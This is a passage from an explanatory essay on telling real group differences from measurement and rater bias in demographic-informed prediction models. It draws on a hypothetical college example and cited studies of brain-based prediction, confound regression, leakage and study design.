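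*Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) compared Black and White Americans with similar recorded scores, which is the right comparison for this test. In a study of children aged 9 to 11, the models underpredicted many cognitive scores more for Black children than for matched White children, and overpredicted problems such as rule-breaking. The direction of these errors is consistent with a model that has picked up group averages. Whether the model also exaggerates the differences between groups depends on how large the errors are relative to the real gaps.

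The direction of the errors matters because a group can have larger errors simply because its behaviour varies more. Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, simulated two groups with the same relationship between brain and behaviour, but made behaviour more varied in one of them. That group had larger errors, with no stereotype involved. In real data on 4,736 children, the average squared error was higher for Black children on 18 of 20 behavioural measures. Yet on 15 of the 20, predictions correlated more strongly with actual scores among Black children.

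### Three explanations for the same mistakes

A model might wrongly classify someone with little education as a low scorer for several reasons. The scan may contain signs of little education, or of something that goes with it, and the model may have learned that people with those signs usually score low. The test may reward schooling more than the ability it is meant to measure, so the model has learned to predict schooling. Or the link between connectivity and ability may differ between people with more and less education.

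There is good evidence that brain data carry demographic information. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features* found that age and sex alone predicted sleep characteristics as well as brain features did. *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered over 100 behavioural measures and found that prediction errors were consistently related to head movement, head shape and sex or gender.

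But brain-based models use more than demographic information. In *Explainable Deep Learning of Resting-State Functional Connectomes Reveals Network Biomarkers* (2026), a model explained 34 percent of the variance in adolescents' crystallised intelligence (roughly, their acquired knowledge), compared with 17.5 percent when random noise replaced the brain data and only the covariates remained. Greene and colleagues likewise found that connectivity was still related to most of the test scores after they adjusted for all their covariates.

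Biased tests can't explain the racial pattern on their own. If the tests understated the ability of participants from racial minorities and the scans reflected only ability, the models would overestimate those participants' test scores and misclassify their low scorers as high scorers, which is the opposite of what happened. The models must also have used something in the scans that correlates with race. They could have learned to use it because the tests are biased or because the groups differ in the ability, perhaps through unequal schooling, and the errors would look the same either way.

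Other research supports the third explanation. *The Transition From Homogeneous to Heterogeneous Machine Learning in Neuropsychiatric Research* (Zhao, Nooner and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 6,839 children that examined the coupling between two brain networks. Weaker coupling was associated with better cognitive performance among children from high-income households and worse performance among children from low-income households.

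A reversal of this kind doesn't fit Greene and colleagues' results well. If the link were reversed among people with little education, the models would misclassify them whether they scored high or low, but the models did relatively well on low scorers with little education. A difference in baseline is more plausible, meaning that less-educated people have somewhat different connectivity at every level of ability. But the models would then make the same errors as if they had learned to treat signs of little education as signs of a low score.

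To test whether the relationship differs between groups, researchers should define the groups in advance, for example by education or income, rather than by the model's mistakes. Li and colleagues did this for race. Predictions for Black participants were more accurate after training only on Black participants than after training only on White participants or on equal numbers of both, so part of the relationship may differ. But they were still less accurate than predictions for White participants.

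### Removing demographics from the features

Researchers often try to prevent these errors with *confound regression*, which residualises the model's input features on age, sex or other characteristics. For the college, this means subtracting each age group's average from its questionnaire scores. In world C, this correctly removes the questionnaire's error of 0.21. In world B, it changes nothing, because the questionnaire shows no gap between the age groups. In world A, it erases a real difference. If half of the learners are older, the refitted model underrates older learners by 0.25 on average and overrates younger learners by the same amount. Deleting the age label instead would have caused errors of only about 0.07.

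In earlier brain research, removing age from the data cut the correlations between brain and behaviour almost to zero. For that reason, *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* kept age when it removed 18 other variables. The correlations may have reflected real changes in the brain and behaviour as people age, or two unrelated trends that both follow age. Confound regression removes them in either case. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) found that most of the demographic information in scans of brain structure came from anatomy rather than image contrast, and warns that removing it indiscriminately could also remove clinically useful information.

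Confound regression can also add the information it was supposed to remove. Suppose 60 percent of younger learners and 40 percent of older learners answer yes to a question, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Subtracting each group's average gives

| Answer | Younger learner | Older learner |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| No | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Before the adjustment, an answer was only a weak clue to age. Now each of the four values occurs in only one age group, so the answer reveals the group. A linear model can't easily use this, because both groups average zero, but a decision tree can, by splitting the values at the right points. In world B, a college could remove age from every question and such a model could still learn the tutors' bias.

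*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in a model that diagnosed attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech. The data covered 126 people and 6,016 features. The model ranked a random person with ADHD above a random person without it 71 percent of the time. After the researchers removed age, sex, education and depression from the features, the figure rose to 86 percent.

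Removing a confound can legitimately improve a model by exposing a signal that the confound had hidden. To check whether this had happened, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each speech feature among the participants, which destroyed any real information about ADHD, and then removed depression from the shuffled features. The model still ranked people correctly 84 percent of the time, so it must have been using information about depression that the adjustment had leaked into the features. The leak came from the features' skewed and uneven distributions, not from the yes-or-no problem above, because the features were continuous. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage in linear models, but they warn that shuffling can miss a leak, as it did in one of their simulations.

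Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) nearly published such a result as a discovery, as they report in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*. They used 264 features of the speech of 231 healthy adults to predict 66 measures of cognitive performance, after removing the effects of sex, age and education from the features. The model predicted only two measures reasonably well, both of them times on a test of attention and mental flexibility. The finding agreed with earlier research and had a plausible explanation. But the predictions got worse without the adjustment, which suggested that the adjustment was leaking information into the features. When the researchers shuffled the speech features, the model did at least as well as with the real ones in 20 percent of runs for one measure and 1.7 percent for the other, so speech probably helped predict only the second.

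Mistakes in the procedure can also lower accuracy. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* reports that estimating the adjustment on training and test data together reduced the correlation between predicted and actual scores on pattern puzzles by 0.09. Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues predicted grip strength from brain scans and found that the choice of adjustment could affect accuracy more than the choice of features or algorithm. A change in accuracy after confound regression is therefore poor evidence of how much a model relied on demographics.

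## How can one study combine the tests?

None of the tests described so far can tell all four of the college's worlds apart. But they miss different distinctions, so the college can learn much more by running several on the same learners.

### What to collect

Suppose the college recruits equal numbers of older and younger learners at the start of a course. Besides its usual records, it needs:

- Answers to 40 questions about persistence instead of ten. Everyone answers all 40, so the college can compare scores from 10, 20 and 40 questions.
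- A separate measure of persistence that depends on neither the learners' own answers nor the tutors. At enrolment, the college could hand out very hard puzzles on paper and time how long people keep trying.
- A second outcome, such as the software log of how long each learner works on a very hard exercise. (The puzzles are on paper because people who dislike computers might give up early on both tasks if both were on a screen, and the two measures would then share an error.)
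- The model's predictions for each learner with the age label unchanged, swapped and removed. The college should randomly vary the form of the cue between a stated age, a year of birth and a first name typical of one generation.

The study should also measure other traits that might explain an age effect, such as planning skill. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* points out that models often leave out campus climate and family support because nobody has collected the data.

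The log is in minutes and the tutors' ratings are not, so the college has to convert one into the other. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, describe a way to do this with a third measure. Within one age group,

minutes per rating point = covariance of questionnaire and minutes ÷ covariance of questionnaire and ratings.

If the covariances are 12 and 1, one rating point is worth 12 minutes. The college can repeat the calculation with the puzzle times in place of the questionnaire. If a point now comes out at 20 minutes, some of the measures probably share errors, perhaps because some people dislike being timed. If the conversion differs between older and younger learners, the log or the ratings may not work in the same way at both ages. Fu and Green wrote about randomised experiments, where the treatment can serve as the third measure. Age can't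 serve as the third measure here, because the study is testing whether the errors depend on age.

### Four worlds, seven tests

The table shows what the college should find with a large sample and accurate measures. As before, the model in World D gives every older learner a fixed bonus of 0.15, and nobody refits it.

| Test | A: real difference | B: tutors' bias | C: faulty questionnaire | D: false assumption | Pairs left confused |
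|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy: effect of including age | Better | Better | Better | Worse | A–B, A–C, B–C |
| Measured trait: weight on age once the model has a perfect separate measure | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | A–C, B–D |
| Invariance: do the questions work alike at both ages? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A–B, A–D, B–D |
| Second outcome: fall in the best weight when the log replaces the ratings | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | A–C, A–D, C–D |
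| Outcome-balanced swap: change in the prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | A–B, A–C, B–C |
| Size of gap: predicted gap minus recorded gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | A–B, A–C, B–C |
| Growth of information: weight with 40 questions | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 | B–D |

The row for the balanced swap covers only courses where older and younger learners with the same questionnaire score get the same ratings. For worlds A to C, we also assume that the model has learned which courses those are. The college's one-line formula would add 0.15 on every course in every world.

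Three of the seven tests (held-out accuracy, the balanced swap and the size of the gap) only separate world D from the rest. A college could get reassuring results from all three and still not know whether its tutors were biased.

It takes two tests to separate all four worlds. The longer questionnaire separates every pair except B and D, and held-out accuracy separates those two. If the 30 new questions are fair, the tests can't separate A and C, because those worlds then give the same weights.

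A safer set has three tests: held-out accuracy to detect world D, invariance to detect world C, and the second outcome to detect world B. These tests support world A only by ruling out the other three, which is risky because a test can also find nothing when the sample is too small. The puzzles give direct evidence for world A, because older learners should do better on them by about half a standard deviation in that world and no better in the others.

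### Half information, half bias

Real cases are likely to be mixtures. Suppose older learners are 0.25 more persistent, the questionnaire is fair, and tutors overrate older learners by 0.075. With ten questions, the weight on age is

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.15.

Half of it is information about persistence and half is the tutors' bias. The college doesn't know this, but it can fit its model to each outcome at each questionnaire length.

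| Outcome | 10 questions | 20 questions | 40 questions | Perfect questionnaire (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors' ratings | 0.150 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Software log | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0 |

Going from 10 to 40 questions raises the reliability by 0.203 and lowers the first weight by 0.051. If the questionnaire is fair, the real gap in persistence is 0.051 ÷ 0.203 = 0.25. That gap accounts for 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the original weight and leaves 0.075 that adding questions will not remove. The weight for the log is 0.075 lower than the first weight at every questionnaire length and approaches zero as the questionnaire gets longer, so the remaining 0.075 comes from the ratings.

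Without the log, the college would know that 0.075 was left over but not why. The cause could be the tutors' bias or planning skill that really helps people persist. If it were planning skill, age would get the same weights for the log as for the ratings.

Without the longer questionnaire, the college would have only the first column. It would know that the tutors' bias towards older learners is 0.075 greater than the log's, but the log's weight of 0.075 would have at least three explanations. Older learners might be 0.25 more persistent, the questionnaire might underrate their persistence by 0.107, or the log might be biased towards them by 0.075, perhaps because they have quieter homes. With 40 questions, the weight would be 0.024, 0.097 or 0.075 respectively. In the last case, persistence does not really differ and the tutors' bias is 0.15, twice what the college would otherwise conclude.

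Even with both tests, one ambiguity remains. If the original ten questions underrate older learners by 0.107 and the 30 new ones are fair, the log's weight also falls to 0.024. The college should therefore compare the age gap on the original questions with the gap on the new ones. Both gaps are 0.25 in the mixed case, but they would be −0.107 and 0 if the original questions were faulty.

Given this split, the college should halve the weight on age rather than keep or delete it. A model that keeps the full weight of 0.15 overrates older learners by 0.075 on average. A refitted model without age overrates younger learners by about the same amount, so the two models predict true persistence equally well.

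With a third or fourth record, the college could estimate every record's bias in a single model. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* did this with eight indicators of patients' health, including costs, chronic conditions and blood tests. The combined measure largely removed the racial disparity found when cost was used to measure health. But when the researchers tested the indicators for racial bias one at a time, all eight differed by race among patients with the same estimated health. Each test relies on the other seven indicators being fair, so the eight results can't all be trusted.

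### How many learners?

In the mixed case, the real gap in persistence is half as large as in world A and the tutors' bias is half as large as in world B, so the college needs about four times as many learners to detect either. It needs about 2,800 learners for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 0.075 difference between the ratings and the log, if each has a reliability of 0.8. It needs about 2,600 to detect the fall in the weight as the questionnaire grows.

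Those figures assume that half of the learners are older. If only a fifth were, the 2,800 would rise to about 4,400. The college should therefore recruit extra older learners. It should also simulate the whole design before it starts. Aguinis and colleagues ran simulations for research on hiring tests, covering more than three million combinations of sample size, minority share, reliability and other conditions.

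Better measurement can be cheaper than recruiting more people. Fu and Green give the example of a researcher with 500 participants, one outcome measure and $5,000 to spend, where each new measure costs $1,000 and each new participant $10. If the measures have a reliability of 0.75, the best use of the money is one more measure and 400 more people. If the reliability is only 0.4, the best use is two more measures and 300 more people, because averaging removes more error when there is more of it. For the college, logging a second hard exercise would reduce the number of learners needed from 2,800 to about 2,100, provided the errors on the two exercises are independent.

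Bias is much harder to measure in intersecting groups. To find out whether the tutors' age bias is 0.075 larger for women than for men, the college would need about 11,000 learners. Four yes-or-no attributes would split its 2,800 learners into 16 groups of 175 at best. One remedy is to pull each small group's estimate towards the overall figure, as Kelley's formula does with a person's score. If the estimated bias for older women is 0.20, the overall figure is 0.075 and the group estimates have a reliability of 0.4, the adjusted estimate is 0.125. This reduces noise but understates the bias for any group that really is unusual.

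### Decide first, then look

Before it collects any data, the college should write down what it means by persistence and which results would count as evidence for which world. Seven independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, have a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as finding no relative bias. If the estimated difference between the ratings and the log is zero in a sample of 2,800 learners, the 95 percent interval still runs from about −0.05 to +0.05. That rules out a relative bias of 0.15, but not one of 0.04.

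The college shouldn't test an explanation on the same data that suggested it. It can search for faulty questions in one half of its sample and estimate the weight on age in the other. For predictions, it can split the learners into five parts, fit the model on four and predict the fifth, then rotate until everyone has a prediction from a model fitted without their data. Statisticians call this *cross-fitting*. Learners with the same tutor should stay in the same part, or the model may learn patterns specific to that tutor. In simulations by Aguinis and Culpepper, predictions for people outside the training sample showed more precisely whether groups' prediction lines differed in height or in slope. Yu and colleagues held out the most recent entering class, which is closer to how a college would use its model.

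### Repeating the study somewhere else

The college could also repeat the study where the real difference in persistence is larger or smaller. With ten fair questions,

weight on age = 0.3 × real gap + tutors' bias.

At a college where older and younger learners are equally persistent, the weight would be 0 if the original 0.15 was all information, 0.15 if it was all bias and 0.075 in the mixed case. The puzzles would measure the gap in persistence at each college. The comparison assumes that tutors are equally biased at both colleges, so it would help if the same tutors rated work from both.

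There is good reason to use data from more than one college. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) reanalyses data from 176 American colleges, published in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions* (Mattern and Patterson, 2013). Among students with the same high school grades and SAT scores, women's first-year grades averaged 0.15 points higher than men's on a scale from 0 to 4. Black students' grades averaged 0.19 points lower than White students', and Hispanic students' grades averaged 0.10 points lower than White students'.

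Results varied widely around these averages. In one entering class the prediction lines for Black and White students were nearly identical, while in many others the difference between two groups' predicted grades reached 0.25 points in either direction. The variation remained after the researchers allowed for sample size, the range of students admitted and the groups' average grades and test scores, so different gaps in measured preparation can't explain all of it. Grading, courses or support may also differ, and a weight estimated at one college may be wrong at another.

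### Predictors or checks?

*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) argues that models that predict which students are at risk should generally not use demographics as inputs, and that developers should instead use them to check whether the predictions work equally well for every group.

One of their reasons is that a teacher can do something about a pupil's absences but not about the pupil's race, and a model that gives weight to race may give less to absences. If a school improves Black pupils' attendance and grades, a model that counts race will also keep part of their predicted risk unchanged, because their race is the same, at least until somebody refits it. Such a model can also underestimate risk, for example by giving a reassuring score to a wealthy White boy who is failing his classes.

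Another reason is biased outcomes. Baker and colleagues recall a 2013 conference paper by Wolff and colleagues, who predicted course grades better after adding an unnamed demographic variable. When questioned, they said it was race. Students from a disadvantaged group had received lower course grades than others with identical assignment grades and participation. Baker and colleagues call this a clear case of a model learning instructors' bias. They may well be right, but the same pattern would appear if assignment grades were a noisy measure of what students knew and the groups differed in average knowledge. A second, blind marking of the coursework would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

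Baker and colleagues also object to the categories. In Seattle, nearly 40 percent of students recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home, so one label covers people with very different histories.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, recommend including demographic attributes, even though they found that adding gender, minority status, financial need and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. They argue that leaving these attributes out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology that preserves existing inequalities. They also point to the effect on who gets flagged. Online students with high financial need dropped out more often than others, yet adding the attributes moved them an average of 60 places down the ranking of dropout risk and moved the others about 105 places up. This would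 be expected if the other features overstated poorer students' risk, just as the questionnaire in world C understates older learners' persistence. The shifts were too small to change the final predictions significantly.

Baker and colleagues reply that including race doesn't avoid the problem. Staff who see race listed as a risk factor may blame a pupil's culture, while staff who see only absences and suspensions may blame the pupil and overlook how the school hands out suspensions. They accept that some models can use demographics, such as when a student receives the prediction and makes the choice, or when little is at stake.

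Their case for checking is strong, but they overstate it when they write that such checks carry none of the risks. In world B, a model without age would look unfair to older learners, and correcting it to match the tutors' ratings would put the tutors' bias back. In world C, the check would correctly show that removing age harms older learners, but the harm would continue until someone repaired the questionnaire.

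### A genuine signal may still be the wrong one to use

This dispute mixes two questions: how much of the 0.15 reflects a real difference in persistence, and whether the college should act on that difference. The study can estimate an answer only to the first.

In world A, the weight is entirely genuine, but someone could still reasonably accept the age term for one use and reject it for another. If the college uses the model to decide whom to admit, some persistent 22-year-olds will lose their places because other people their age are less persistent. If it uses the model to decide whom to offer free coaching, younger learners will get more offers because of the weight. They need coaching more on average, and a mistaken offer does little harm.

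Conversely, in world C the weight reflects no difference in persistence, but the college might keep it for a term while it rewrites the questions.

The decision should also depend on what else the college could do. In world A, including age cuts the average squared error by 0.0054. Asking 30 more questions cuts the error from 0.30 to about 0.10. Once those questions have been asked, leaving age out raises the error by less than 0.001.
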